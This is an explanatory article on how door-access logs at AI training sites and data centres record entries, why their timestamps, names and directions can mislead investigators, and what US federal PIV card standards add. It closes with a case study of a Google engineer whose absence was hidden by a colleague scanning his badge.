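# Physical access logging at AI training sites and data centres

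## How a door-access system records who entered, where and when

An access control system is the set of cards, readers, door controllers and software that controls who may pass through a door and records each attempt. Offices, hospitals and data centres use these systems instead of metal keys. An administrator can cancel a lost card without changing a lock. The system's access log lists what happened at every door, and each record in it is called an access event. *The Basics of Physical Access Control* (Brennan, 2024), an introduction written for the Security Industry Association, describes how administrators produce reports from the log by person, place, period and kind of event.

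For a company that trains large AI models, the log matters because someone inside the building can reach things that a remote attacker has to work much harder to get. The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, which a thief can copy as files. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. The files run to terabytes, so a thief has to send them over a network or carry them out on a drive. Research ideas are easier to take, because a visitor can memorise an algorithm after a few minutes at a whiteboard that shows it. The IAPS report also describes attackers who measure a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys, which is presumably easier for someone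 who can stand next to the rack.

AI developers publish little about their door-access systems. But there is no sign that they buy special equipment, and the standards and manuals for ordinary systems are public.

### One badge at one door

Suppose an engineer, T. Brandt, wants to enter a data hall, the room where the servers stand. Brandt holds a badge to the reader beside the door. The badge is a credential, which is anything a person presents to a reader, such as a card, phone, PIN or fingerprint. *Automatic Access Control Systems*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), explains that the reader gives off radio waves that supply enough power for the badge to send back its code.

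The reader passes the code, as a string of ones and zeros, to the controller without deciding whether to grant access. The controller is a small computer near the door that may serve one door or several. Some equipment produces its first records at this point. For example, the door controller described in *Event logger service*, a manual from the Swedish manufacturer Axis, generates one event for activity at the reader and another that contains the card data.

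The controller then looks up the code in its stored access rights and checks that the matching credential is enabled, in date and allowed to open this door at this hour. If every check passes, the controller records that it granted entry and releases the lock. *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a US government guide, describes a layout in which the controller makes this decision, while staff enrol people and credentials at a server connected to the controllers, which also logs system events. At some other sites, the controller refers the decision to a guard or a central program before it opens anything.

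ONVIF's *Door Control Service Specification* (2019) describes the timers that run after a controller grants access. ONVIF is an industry body that publishes common interfaces for security equipment, with contributors such as Bosch, Honeywell and Siemens. The lock stays released for a fixed period. If Brandt opens the door in that time, a sensor in the frame reports the change and a second timer starts. If the door is still open when that timer ends, the controller treats it as held open too long. If Brandt walks away without opening the door, the lock engages again, and a controller that supports the feature records that nobody used the grant.

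ONVIF's *PACS Architecture and Design Considerations* (2018) notes that installers usually mount a reader only on the outer side of a door. On the inside, a push bar or motion sensor, known as a request-to-exit device, releases the door without identifying the person leaving. The log of such a door therefore records names only for arrivals. It can be evidence that someone came in at two in the morning, but not of how long they stayed.

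### The event record

The example below shows how the system might record Brandt's attempt. The details are invented, and the example uses a failed attempt because a refusal fills every field.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48213 | The controller's running count of events |
| Credential number | 0071 5520 | The badge |
| Person | T. Brandt | A look-up in the list of badge holders |
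| Reader | DH2-04 (data hall 2, corridor side) | The controller's configuration |
| Direction | In | The label that an installer gave the reader |
| Time | 2026-03-11 02:14:07 UTC | The controller's clock |
| Result | Refused | The controller's decision |
| Reason | Not permitted at this time | The rule that the credential failed |

In each log entry, only the credential number comes from the badge. Every other field depends on settings that staff configured or data that the controller maintains, and can be wrong even when the badge, reader and lock all work as designed.

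ONVIF's *Access Control Service Specification* (2021) requires an event for a recognised credential to identify the credential and the access point, but makes the holder's name optional. In the sample record in the Axis manual, the field for the holder's name contains an internal code, so anyone who wants the name has to look it up elsewhere. If an administrator has reissued the badge or edited the list of holders since the event, the look-up may return the wrong person.

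The direction recorded for a passage depends on how the door's readers are labelled. ONVIF treats each side of a door as a separate access point that controls passage one way, and the equipment does not observe which way a person walks. One wrong label therefore reverses the recorded direction of every passage at that reader. This kind of error affected the British criminal case against the nurse Lucy Letby, in which the prosecution relied partly on door-swipe data for staff entering and leaving an intensive care ward. According to The Independent's *CPS admits mistakes in Lucy Letby trial over ‘door swipe’ evidence*, prosecutors acknowledged that the data for one door carried the wrong labels and corrected them for her retrial on a single charge, at which the jury convicted her. LBC's *Error ridden Lucy Letby door-swipe data was used* reports that the data had also served as evidence relating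 to eight other children, and that prosecutors saw "no meaningful impact" on the trial. The error had remained in the log even though lawyers on both sides had every reason to examine it.

Entries and refusals are only part of what a log contains. The main types of event are these:

| Event | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Entry granted | The controller accepts a credential |
| Entry taken | The door opens after a grant |
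| Entry not taken | The release time runs out and nobody has opened the door |
| Entry refused | The controller rejects a credential, or does not recognise it |
| Duress | Someone types a PIN reserved for use under threat |
| Exit request | Someone uses the push bar, button or motion sensor on the inside |
| Door forced open | The door opens without a grant or an exit request |
| Door held open | The door stays open past its time limit |
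| Tamper or fault | Someone opens a device's casing, or a component fails |
| Configuration change | An administrator adds, alters or removes a door, area or credential |

The most important distinction in the table is between "granted" and "taken". ONVIF requires a device to send the "granted" event as soon as it decides to allow access, whether or not anyone then walks in. Support for "taken" is optional. On a system without it, anyone who treats grants as entries is assuming that each person allowed through a door went in.

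If a device refuses a badge that is both expired and outside its permitted hours, ONVIF's rules have it send only one reason, and the standard leaves the choice to the manufacturer. A security team that counts night-time attempts by searching for "not permitted at this time" will therefore miss any that the controller recorded as "expired". After-hours alerts, which warn of entry at the wrong hour, rely on the same fields.

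### Clocks that disagree

Each controller stamps events with its own clock, and clocks drift. Suppose the controller at the hall door keeps correct time, but the one at a locked cage inside the hall runs three minutes slow. On another night, Brandt enters the hall at 02:14:00 and the cage at 02:15:30, but the log records the cage entry at 02:12:30. Sorted by time, the log shows Brandt entering the cage ninety seconds before the hall. An investigator might wrongly conclude that Brandt had slipped into the hall behind a colleague, or that somebody else had a copy of the badge.

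If the first door's clock is ahead of true time by *e₁* and the second door's by *e₂* (negative for a slow clock), the recorded order of two events reverses whenever *e₁ − e₂* is greater than the real interval between them. In the example, *e₁ − e₂* is 0 − (−3), or three minutes, and the real interval is a minute and a half. Sequence numbers do not help, because each controller counts only its own events.

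Clock errors can also make a log show two people in a room together when they were never there at the same time. For example, a room may have two doors on different controllers, one with a clock that is three minutes slow. If one person leaves by the accurate door at 02:20 and another enters by the slow door at 02:21, the log records the second person's entry as 02:18. It then shows both people in the room from 02:18 to 02:20, when the first person was alone. Some high-security rooms operate under two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone in the space, and the log would wrongly suggest compliance for those two minutes.

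The usual way to keep clocks in agreement is to have every controller, server and video recorder take its time from a common source over the network, generally through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* warns that without reliable synchronisation, working out what happened in an incident can become extremely difficult. The precision needed depends on the use. The manufacturer LenelS2 advises customers to keep machines synchronised to the minute, and preferably within 15 seconds, so that the video clip attached to a "granted" event shows the person at the door. Recording in UTC, as Axis does, also avoids ambiguous timestamps during the hour that occurs twice when summer time ends.

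On some equipment, clock errors can cause events to be lost as well as recorded in the wrong order. Schneider Electric's *Access Events delivery stopped after work well for a long time*, a 2018 support note for its older Continuum line, reports that a difference of several seconds between the clocks of controllers and workstations could lose access events. When the difference exceeded three minutes, the workstations stopped receiving events altogether. Newer products may well behave better, but the note shows that a log can have few or no entries because of a fault.

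### When the controller loses the server

Door controllers keep a copy of the access rights they need, because a door that stopped working when the network failed would trap people or lock them out. Verkada's *Offline Operation*, a manual page from a maker of cloud-connected door systems, gives an example in which the internet link fails at eight in the morning. At nine, an administrator issues a badge to a new employee. At ten, an existing employee can open the front door but the new one cannot, because the controller is still using the configuration it received before eight. When the link returns at eleven, the controller fetches the new settings within seconds and the new badge works.

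The same delay applies to cancelled badges, which is the greater security concern. If the company had dismissed someone at nine and cancelled their badge, the badge would have kept opening the door until eleven.

During the outage the controller writes events to its own memory, and it uploads them when the connection returns. The size of that memory varies widely. Schneider Electric gives a default of 1,000 events, at 68 bytes each, for its Continuum controllers, and administrators can raise that limit if the controller has spare memory. LenelS2 gives 20,000 records for its first-generation door controllers, which it calls nodes, and 100,000 for the second generation. Verkada quotes one to three months of storage, depending on use. If people pass through a door 400 times a day and each passage produces five events (granted, unlocked, opened, closed, locked), the controller records 2,000 events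 a day. At that rate, a memory of 1,000 events fills in twelve hours, one of 20,000 in ten days and one of 100,000 in fifty days.

When the memory on a Verkada controller is full, new events permanently overwrite the oldest. The lost events may well come from the start of an outage, which is a problem if somebody caused the outage on purpose.

Events can also go missing while the network is up. The Axis controller holds at most 30,000 events. Under extremely heavy activity, it drops some and records how many it dropped. An administrator can also set an "ignore filter", which keeps matching events out of the log unless another rule marks them as alarms. These filters have a legitimate use, because a busy door produces many unimportant events, but they make the log's completeness depend on settings as well as hardware. By default, Axis controllers on the same network copy their events to one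 another, which protects against the loss of a single device.

### Layers of a site

A data centre normally has several boundaries, one inside another: the perimeter fence and gate, the building entrance, the data hall, often a cage around one customer's equipment, and finally the rack, the locked cabinet that holds the servers. *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a US federal guide, similarly divides a site into "controlled" areas such as a lobby, "limited" areas near something valuable, and "exclusion" areas that give direct access to it. Under the guide, the proof of identity needed increases at each step inwards, from one factor to three.

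The log's precision depends on the readers at the inner layers. A reader at the gate records that a badge entered the site, while a reader on the rack links the badge to particular machines. If the innermost reader is at the hall door, and six people were in the hall when a drive disappeared, the log lists all six but provides no way to choose among them. The problem is worse in a building that several companies share. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* points out that people unknown to a customer may have access to the same hall and come close to the customer's equipment.

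*The data hall*, by the NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, suggests that a customer with its own hall or suite consider an access control system independent of the building operator's. It also mentions locks with an audit function, which keep their own record and need no supporting infrastructure, and anti-passback, a rule that typically refuses a second entry on the same badge until the system has registered an exit. This form of anti-passback needs readers on both sides of the door. CPNI's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* adds that the customer's perimeter includes the meet-me room, where its network physically connects to others. That room may be far from the customer's cage.

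When a customer runs its own access system, the operator's log covers the gate and the building, and the customer's covers the cage. An investigator has to join the two sets of records, which may use different badge numbers and clocks. *Physical Access Control Systems 101* lists the inability to correlate logs across an organisation among the drawbacks of stand-alone systems.

Where a door has no reader, a paper log can record some of the entries. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PE-3 Physical Access Control*, the university's rule for rooms that house important computer systems, allows handwritten logs, automated logs or a mixture. The reliability of a visitor's signature depends on the visitor's honesty and on somebody checking it. Many buildings unlock their entrances during business hours, so people can enter without presenting a credential, and the outermost doors may have neither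 paper nor badge records for much of the day. Under ONVIF's specification, the alarms for forced and held doors are also off while a door is unlocked.

### The badge and the person

Tailgating means following an authorised person through a door without presenting a credential. It is easy and often looks like good manners, and an ordinary door cannot detect it. Brandt's badge produces one grant and the door opens once, but two people go in. The forced-door alarm does not sound because ONVIF has devices mask it during a granted entry, and the held-door alarm does not sound if the second person is quick. Turnstiles address this by letting one person through at a time. A mantrap is a small space between two doors, the first of which must close before the second can open. It makes tailgating harder, though two people can still share the space unless it is very small or a sensor counts them.

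The absence of a record is weak evidence that someone was absent, because they may have tailgated another person or used an unmonitored route. LBC reports that a public inquiry into the Letby case heard that some staff could have entered the neonatal unit through a further door without being recorded.

A record of entry doesn't prove that the cardholder was the person who entered. The NPSA's guidance says of a card and reader that "it is the card that is authorised NOT the person". Someone else can borrow, steal or copy a card, and copying is easiest with older types that send their code without encryption. A PIN stops a thief who has only the card, but the owner can tell a friend the number. A fingerprint or iris scan ties the event much more closely to a person but slows entry, and the NPSA recommends combining one with a card at the most secure doors. It also warns that the system cannot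 defend itself against an attack in which an insider colludes. An insider with a valid fingerprint can still hold the door for someone else.

The record of the refused attempt at 02:14:07 shows only that someone or something presented the code of Brandt's badge, 0071 5520, at reader DH2-04. Placing Brandt in the corridor at that moment requires other evidence, such as video. Even if the controller had granted entry, the record would not show that Brandt was in the room.

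## The US federal identity card: tying a log entry to a person

An ordinary badge record identifies a credential, so anyone reading it has to assume that the credential's owner was at the door. The best documented attempt to make that assumption safer is the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, which grew out of a 2004 US presidential directive. Federal employees and contractors use it to enter buildings and log in to computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, sets the current rules for the card in *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* (FIPS 201-3, 2022). *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* (Ferraiolo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) explains how to use the card at doors.

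AI companies do not have to follow either document, but NIST lets anyone use the door guidelines, and organisations outside government can issue a compatible card, called PIV-I. A private site with its own cards can also use the methods as a benchmark, because NIST has published how each check works and how much confidence to place in it.

### Issuing and registering a card

FIPS 201-3 sets requirements for identity proofing (checking that applicants are who they say they are) and for accrediting the organisations that issue cards. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and manages buildings for the US government, also reviews issuers every year. According to GSA's *FIPS 201 Evaluation Program*, an issuer can bring its cards to the laboratory or send in test results.

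The finished card contains a small processor and two pairs of cryptographic keys for proving identity. The private key in each pair never leaves the card. The public key appears in a certificate, a file that the issuing authority signs to confirm that the key belongs to that card. One private key works whenever the card is near a reader, while the other works only after the holder has entered a PIN or, on some cards, matched a fingerprint. The card also stores signed fingerprint data if the issuer could collect usable prints.

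Before a new card can open any doors, each site usually registers it at a station that reads the certificate, checks that it is valid, and verifies that the card holds the matching private key. GSA's *Physical Access Control Systems (PACS) Functional Requirements and Test Cases (FRTC)* (2025), the test manual for door systems sold to federal agencies, also includes a biometric check of the cardholder at registration. An administrator then decides which doors the person may use.

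The name in the log is therefore only as reliable as the issuer's original identity check. Someone who obtained a card under a false identity would pass every later check, and the log would show the false name each time.

Some people at a federal site carry weaker credentials than PIV cards. Agencies do not have to give PIV cards to people they employ for six months or less, and someone who has forgotten a card may receive a temporary badge instead. The rules require temporary badges to be electronically distinguishable from PIV cards, so a door system can record the difference. If it doesn't, an investigator may trust a day badge from the front desk as much as a card issued after identity proofing.

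### A fixed number and a signed answer

Many older access cards send the same number to every reader. *PIV in PACS* (2009), a bulletin on the first edition of NIST's door access guidelines, described federal systems that did not assure the cardholder's identity and cards that were easy to clone.

A common format for these cards has 26 bits. Eight identify the site, sixteen identify the card and two help detect transmission errors. That allows 2⁸ = 256 site codes and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 card numbers for each. Without central coordination, two sites can issue cards with identical numbers, and a door system that receives both will treat the two holders as one person. The same thing can happen if a system shortens a long number before looking it up. GSA now calls for 128-bit credential numbers and for reports that can show the whole number.

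PIV cards originally supported a similar method, in which the system only read an identifier from the card. The issuer had signed the identifier, so a system that checked the signature could detect any alteration. But the check could not detect an exact copy, which has the same valid signature. NIST rates this method as giving "little or no" confidence in the holder's identity and has deprecated it.

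The replacement requires the card to do a calculation that depends on its private key. As Ferraiolo and colleagues describe it, the simplest version has six steps:

1. The reader gets an identifier from the card and obtains the card's certificate, either from the card or from a local store.
2. The reader sends the card a challenge, a fresh random number *r*.
3. The card uses its private key *k* to compute a signature, *s* = Sign(*k*, *r*), and sends it back.
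4. The reader or controller computes Verify(*K*, *r*, *s*), where *K* is the public key in the certificate. The check succeeds only if *s* came from the private key that matches *K*.
5. The system checks that the certificate is in date, that its signatures lead back to an authority the site trusts, and that the issuer has not revoked it.
6. The system looks up the identifier in its list of access rights and decides whether to open this door.

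A recording of yesterday's exchange will not pass today's check, because its signature is on yesterday's random number. Copying all the readable data from the card is not enough either, since that data does not include the private key *k* needed to sign. If the engineer T. Brandt carried such a card, a successful check in the log would be good evidence that the genuine card had responded, but not that Brandt was holding it.

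The main drawback of signing is that it takes longer than reading a fixed number, because it requires a lot of computation for the small chip in a card. Registering certificates in advance saves some of that time, and elliptic-curve keys are generally faster than the older RSA type. A site might leave the old method switched on for busy doors, but then a log entry could come from either kind of check. GSA's 2023 edition of *Functional Requirements and Test Cases* includes a test in which examiners set a reader to an approved mode and present older card types, all of which the reader must refuse.

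Revocation in step 5 may not take effect immediately. Checking every card with the issuer at every door can be slow, and is impossible if the network is down, so many systems keep a local copy of each card's status. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend updating the copy at least once every 24 hours. GSA tests whether a system can be set to update it every six hours or more often. If a system refreshes its copy at 08:00 and the issuer revokes Brandt's card at 09:00, the card could keep working until 14:00 on a six-hour cycle, or until 08:00 the next day on a 24-hour one. A local administrator can stop the card working sooner by cancelling Brandt's access rights directly.

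### How many factors each area needs

NIST sorts proofs of identity into three factors: something a person has, such as a card; something they know, such as a PIN; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The number of factors required to open a door depends on the area behind it.

| Area | Usual basis for admission | Minimum factors | One way to meet the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Belonging to the organisation | 1 | The card signs a challenge |
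| Limited | Belonging to a group or having a role | 2 | The card signs a challenge after the holder enters a PIN |
| Exclusion | Individual permission | 3 | The card signs a challenge, and the holder enters a PIN and matches a fingerprint |

Adding checks does not always add authentication factors. A door that uses both of the card's keys, with a PIN required for the second, still checks only two factors, the card and the PIN, because both keys prove possession of the same card.

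NIST counts a fingerprint check as one factor if the system has not challenged the card. The reader compares the finger with data on the card, but the card might be fake. The holder also enters a PIN to release the fingerprint data, but the PIN doesn't count because the card itself checks it. If an attendant watches the process, NIST counts two factors because a fake card is less likely to succeed. If the card also signs a challenge, the system can trust the PIN check as well, and the total rises to three.

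Factors can also accumulate from door to door. Suppose Brandt's card signs a challenge at the building entrance, Brandt passes a fingerprint check at an inner corridor, and the data hall requires the card and a PIN. Brandt has supplied all three factors by the time the hall opens, but the hall's record is evidence only of the card and PIN. An investigator who wants to rely on the fingerprint has to find the corridor record and show that the same person went through both doors.

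Ferraiolo and colleagues therefore allow this approach only where there are protections against tailgating. One is a gate that admits one person per check. Another is a system that opens the inner door only if the person passed the outer one recently enough that it is reasonable to believe they have not left since. Many doors have no reader on the inside, so it may be impossible to tell from the log whether they left.

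A federal agency that shares a building with private tenants may need its own door system. In that case, Ferraiolo and colleagues do not count checks made at the building entrance. An AI company that rents a hall in a shared data centre is in a similar position. Unless it can obtain and trust the building operator's records, it should require all the authentication factors it needs at its own doors.

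### What a PIN and a fingerprint add

PIV PINs have six to eight digits, and the card blocks itself after too many wrong attempts. Biometric Update's *NIST updates federal PIV standards to better align with FIPS 201* reports that NIST's revised card specification caps consecutive attempts at ten. A thief with ten attempts has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a randomly chosen six-digit PIN, but PINs that people choose themselves may be easier to guess.

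A willing owner can still share the PIN along with the card. An attacker can also trick the owner into revealing the PIN, for example through a fake web page. At a one-factor door the card alone is enough, and in 2023 someone at Google scanned a badge for an absent engineer.

A fingerprint or iris match is much harder to lend, which is a strong reason to use one at a room containing model weights. Even so, it has gaps:

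- Some people have no fingerprints that a reader can use. NIST's recommended alternative is a card and PIN, so two people may pass the same door on different evidence.
- Some readers have accepted artificial fingerprints. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend readers with a proven ability to reject them, especially at limited and exclusion areas.
- European and Illinois law restrict how employers collect and keep biometric data, so a company may not be free to use the same check at every site.

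None of these checks detects tailgating, so even a door with a three-factor check needs something like a turnstile or a well-designed entry vestibule.

Coercion is even harder to detect, because if someone threatens Brandt, the card, PIN and finger are all genuine and every check succeeds. A duress PIN helps only if Brandt remembers it and is willing to risk using it. Otherwise the record correctly identifies Brandt but doesn't show that Brandt acted under threat.

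### The link from reader to controller

Once the card has responded, the reader has to send the result to the controller. Many systems still use a connection called Wiegand, which carries data only in that direction. It is slow, and typical installations send only about 10 to 15 bytes, which is enough for a card number but not for a certificate or a signature.

The controller cannot send a challenge to the card over a one-way link, so any cryptographic check has to happen in the reader, on the unprotected side of the door. The controller receives only a number, and the log entry looks the same whether the reader verified a signature or merely copied the number from an old card. The entry is therefore evidence only that the controller received that number on the wire assigned to that reader.

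The Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP) carries messages both ways between the reader and the controller. "Supervised" means that the controller contacts the reader regularly and can detect when it stops responding. In its secure form, OSDP also encrypts the traffic. The controller can then issue the challenge and check the signature on the protected side of the wall.

GSA requires a two-way connection between the reader and the door system, over Ethernet or a type of serial cable called RS-485. Security decisions must happen inside the protected area, with exceptions for readers that have compensating protections such as tamper switches and certified cryptography. Encrypting the link is optional, but a manufacturer that offers encryption must pass GSA's test for it, and one that uses OSDP for encryption must use the secure form with AES encryption of at least 128 bits. Because GSA approval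 does not guarantee an encrypted link, a buyer who cares about the log should ask about encryption separately.

### Reported weaknesses and what they do to a record

Researchers and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have reported security flaws in cards, readers and controllers. How a flaw affects the log depends on which component has it.

A weakness in a card can let someone impersonate it. The log then records a real event under the wrong name, though the time and door may still be correct. With fixed-number cards, impersonation is a realistic explanation for any surprising entry. Ferraiolo and colleagues cite researchers who read contactless cards from at least 25 centimetres away, and reports of eavesdropping on a card's exchange with a reader from about 10 metres. The signed challenge removes most of this doubt, because neither kind of interception reveals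 the private key.

If the flaw is in a reader, the system may record a false check, such as a fingerprint match with an artificial finger. A compromised reader or an exposed link might also pass a number to the controller when no card is present. An investigator would then have reason to question every log entry from that reader during the period of exposure, including those for people with strong cards.

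Controller flaws are the most damaging. Someone who takes over a controller may open a door without leaving a record, or create a record of an entry that never happened. If the controller serves several doors, the logs for all of them become doubtful. A strong card doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to present one.

Ferraiolo and colleagues judged the probability of successful sophisticated attacks on the cards and door systems to be "extremely low", though they thought the impact could be moderate to high. The estimate dates from 2018 and they gave no data for it, so it seems a weak basis for trusting the log at a site whose operators expect well-funded thieves.

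### What GSA requires in the audit records

GSA tests complete door systems and publishes a list of approved products. Examiners use valid cards and cards with deliberate faults, including altered fingerprint data, certificates copied from other cards, a private key that does not match its certificate, and revoked credentials. The system has to reject the faulty cards at registration, at the door or both.

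The current edition of the tests dates from August 2025. It still cites FIPS 201-3 and the 2018 door guidelines, which Ferraiolo and colleagues wrote for the previous version of the card standard. It also cites NIST's July 2024 revisions of the technical specifications for the card's interfaces and cryptography, and UL 2610, the safety standard for alarm equipment that replaced UL 1076 in July 2025.

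Twelve of the requirements concern auditing and logging. Together they would answer many of the questions that an ordinary badge record leaves open:

| Question about an entry | What the system must record |
|---|---|
| Did the genuine card answer? | Whether each challenge passed or failed, and the result of the certificate checks |
| Was the card's status up to date? | The periodic checks of certificates and revocation |
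| What did the reader ask for? | All readers and their modes |
| Who gave this person access? | The dates on which people gained or lost access, and who was responsible |
| Had someone altered the system? | Every configuration change made through software, and whether new settings reached the equipment |
| Where else did the card go? | The card's recent activity and last known location |
| Was there an alarm? | Doors forced or propped open |

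An administrator can use a central computer to change how many factors a reader requires, and some systems do this on a timetable. The same door could require a card, PIN and fingerprint by day and only a card at night. Without a history of the reader's settings, an investigator cannot tell how many factors it checked before logging a "granted" event.

GSA also allows systems to offer an option to ignore particular certificate faults, which a site might use to avoid locking out staff because of an issuer's mistake. When the system ignores a fault, it must log a warning and keep the faulty certificate, with enough detail to link the two. An investigator who looks only at grants and refusals would miss the warning.

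Examiners check most of the logging requirements by reading the system's logs and reports. For the cryptographic checks, they also monitor traffic between components, which makes it harder for a product to pass by logging a check it skipped. GSA assigns its highest severity level to the cryptographic logging and the middle level to the other eleven requirements. The manufacturer of a product already on the list has 30 days to fix a problem at the highest level and 90 days to fix one at the middle level. If the problem isn't fixed by then, GSA moves the product to a list of removed products.

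These requirements specify what the system records but do much less to protect the records afterwards. For a challenge, the system is required to record only a pass or a fail. If it also kept the random number and the card's signature, an investigator could repeat the verification months later, and someone editing the log could not forge a valid signature without the card. Instead, the investigator has to trust the recorded result. None of the twelve requirements calls for a tamper-evident log, so an approved product could verify Brandt's card, PIN and fingerprint correctly and still let an administrator later change the name in the record without leaving a trace.

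## Google, 2023: a badge scanned for an absent engineer

In December 2023, the door system at a Google office in California recorded an engineer, Linwei Ding, arriving on three days when he was in China. Another employee had scanned his badge. Nothing suggests that the badge, the reader or the log malfunctioned, so only another record could have shown that the entries were false.

Ding wrote software that helped chips run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Federal prosecutors later charged him with stealing trade secrets about those data centres. He copied the files over the network, most of them months before the first known time someone scanned his badge for him. The false entries helped to hide where he was but played no part in the copying.

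### Google's controls

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes how Google protected its buildings and its network. Employees had to badge in at front entrances, and only certain badges gave access to some floors and areas. Cameras covered most building entrances. Guests had to register in advance and stay with an escort. Employees logged in to the network with two-factor authentication, and Google recorded their file transfers.

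Google also kept a single database of badge times and places, two-factor records, and the internet (IP) addresses from which people logged in. An IP address roughly indicates where a computer is. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the same employee's account reached the network from an address in another, the system would alert the security team. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) calls this alert the "Impossible Location Signal". It is a correlation rule, an automatic check that compares access events with another record.

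Google also told employees to report any work they did from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for people travelling to certain countries, including China.

Prosecutors had a reason to describe Google's security favourably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The defence argued that the security was inadequate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Neither indictment describes how well the location alert worked in practice.

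### Three scans in December

On 24 November 2023, Ding presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. On 2 December, while still in China, he uploaded files from Google's network to a personal account, and Google noticed the upload. The Wire China (2026), a news site whose reporter attended the trial, reported that there were 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that Ding was about to leave and recruit his colleagues.

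Before his trip, Ding gave his badge to his intern and asked her to swipe it from time to time. She did so on Monday 4, Wednesday 6 and Friday 8 December.

At 9 a.m. that Friday, which was 1 a.m. in China, a Google investigator named Bradley Fuller spoke to Ding by video. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. Ding said he was not looking for another job, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files in his possession. Fuller then closed the case. It is not publicly known whether he looked at the badge log. If he did, he would have found at least two recent arrivals at the office, which would have reassured him that Ding was coming in.

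Ding came back to California later that month and resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, Google learned about the Beijing presentation from someone outside the company. Investigators then searched his network history, found the earlier uploads, and reviewed video from the entrance to his building. The video showed the other employee scanning his badge on all three days. She told Google that Ding had asked her to do it.

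The Wire China describes another badge event. Google had suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip, but he entered the campus on a guest badge at 7:30 the next morning. He tried repeatedly to log in, and half an hour later he deleted thousands of exported files from his work laptop, which Google had not yet locked. An alert on his own badge number would not have caught this entry unless someone had linked the guest badge to his name.

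### What the location alert could catch

An employee may or may not have a badge entry on a given day, and may log in from near the office, from far away or not at all. The table shows the result a rule like Google's would give for each combination.

| | Login near the office | Login from far away | No login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge entry | No alert: the records agree | Alert: someone else may have the badge or the account | No alert: there is nothing to compare |
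| No badge entry | No alert, though the person may have tailgated | No alert: it looks like ordinary remote work | No alert: it looks like a day off |

The rule catches one combination out of six. A second rule could flag people who log in at the office without having badged in, which would catch some tailgating. A badge scan with no login is harder to check because there is no network record to compare it with, so anyone who lends out a badge and stays offline will escape this kind of check.

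Ding was online at least on 8 December, when he took Fuller's call. The Wire China reports that Google should have known from his laptop's IP address that he was in China, and that it failed to flag the conflict with his badge records. He therefore seems to have produced the combination the alert was meant to catch.

Whether two records conflict also depends on the time between them. A common rule is that they conflict if the person could not have made the journey in that time. If the two places are a distance *d* apart and the fastest plausible speed is *v*, the journey takes at least *d*/*v*. Beijing is about 9,500 kilometres from Google's offices in California, and an airliner flies at about 900 kilometres an hour, so *d*/*v* is roughly ten and a half hours.

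On that test, the upload from China on 2 December does not conflict with the scan on 4 December, because Ding had time to fly home. The video call conflicts with the scan on 8 December if the scan took place before about half past seven that evening, so any scan during the working day would conflict. For 4 and 6 December, the answer depends on whether Ding logged in close to the time of each scan, which is not on the public record. Google has not published the formula it used.

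### Why no alert exposed him

The indictments do not mention an alert about the three scans or explain why there was none, so any explanation is inference.

Google's systems may have had the wrong location, since a person abroad can appear to be in the United States by connecting through a server there. This would also explain why the automatic limits on access from China did not prevent the upload on 2 December, though the limits may have allowed uploads. But there is no report that Ding disguised his address, and The Wire China's account suggests that the address was available to check.

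Another possibility is that the rule compared only records made close together. If it looked for logins within an hour of a badge scan, for example, a nine o'clock call and an eleven o'clock scan would not have triggered it.

Alternatively, the system may have generated an alert that nobody acted on. Google's security staff testified that one of their systems captured about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and that another recorded six million uploads and downloads. Those figures describe computer activity, not badge alerts, but they suggest how much data the team had to sift.

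Badge lending may have made the problem worse. According to The Wire China, the intern testified that scanning a colleague's badge was fairly common after Google told staff in 2023 to return to the office. She had an obvious interest in making her own conduct sound normal, but the claim is plausible, because an attendance requirement gives staff a reason to fake badge entries that has nothing to do with theft. Suppose that on a given day one in a thousand of 160,000 people worked from far away while a colleague swiped their badge. The rule would produce 160 alerts, nearly all of them about attendance, and analysts might reasonably stop treating them as urgent. The rate is invented, but even a much lower one would make a case like Ding's hard to spot. Badge lending would cause the same kind of false alarm in statistical detectors, which look for unusual patterns of movement.

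The Wire China reported that Google "failed to flag" the conflict, which suggests that there was no alert, rather than one that was ignored. But a reporter in the courtroom may not have been able to tell which had happened.

### Other checks that might have worked

Video is the only check we can be sure works in this case, because it is how Google found the false entries. It worked late, and only because the footage still existed. By 29 December, the three scans were 21 to 25 days old. A site that kept video for two weeks would have lost the footage of all three, but keeping it for 90 days would have been ample. Google's cameras covered only "most" entrances, so a more careful helper might have found a door without a camera.

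Random video checks would have been of little use. If reviewers compare a share *p* of all badge entries with the footage, their chance of seeing at least one of three false scans is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. That is 14% if they check one entry in twenty and 49% if they check one in five, but checking one in five would be an enormous amount of work at a company of Google's size. Software could compare every face at the door with the photograph on file, but it would use biometric data, which is subject to legal limits.

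When Fuller called Ding on 8 December, Google was already investigating Ding, and the log already contained the false entries for 4 and 6 December. Two short video clips, watched before the call, would have shown someone else holding the badge. Of all the changes Google could have made, requiring investigators to pull the video for a suspect's recent entries seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

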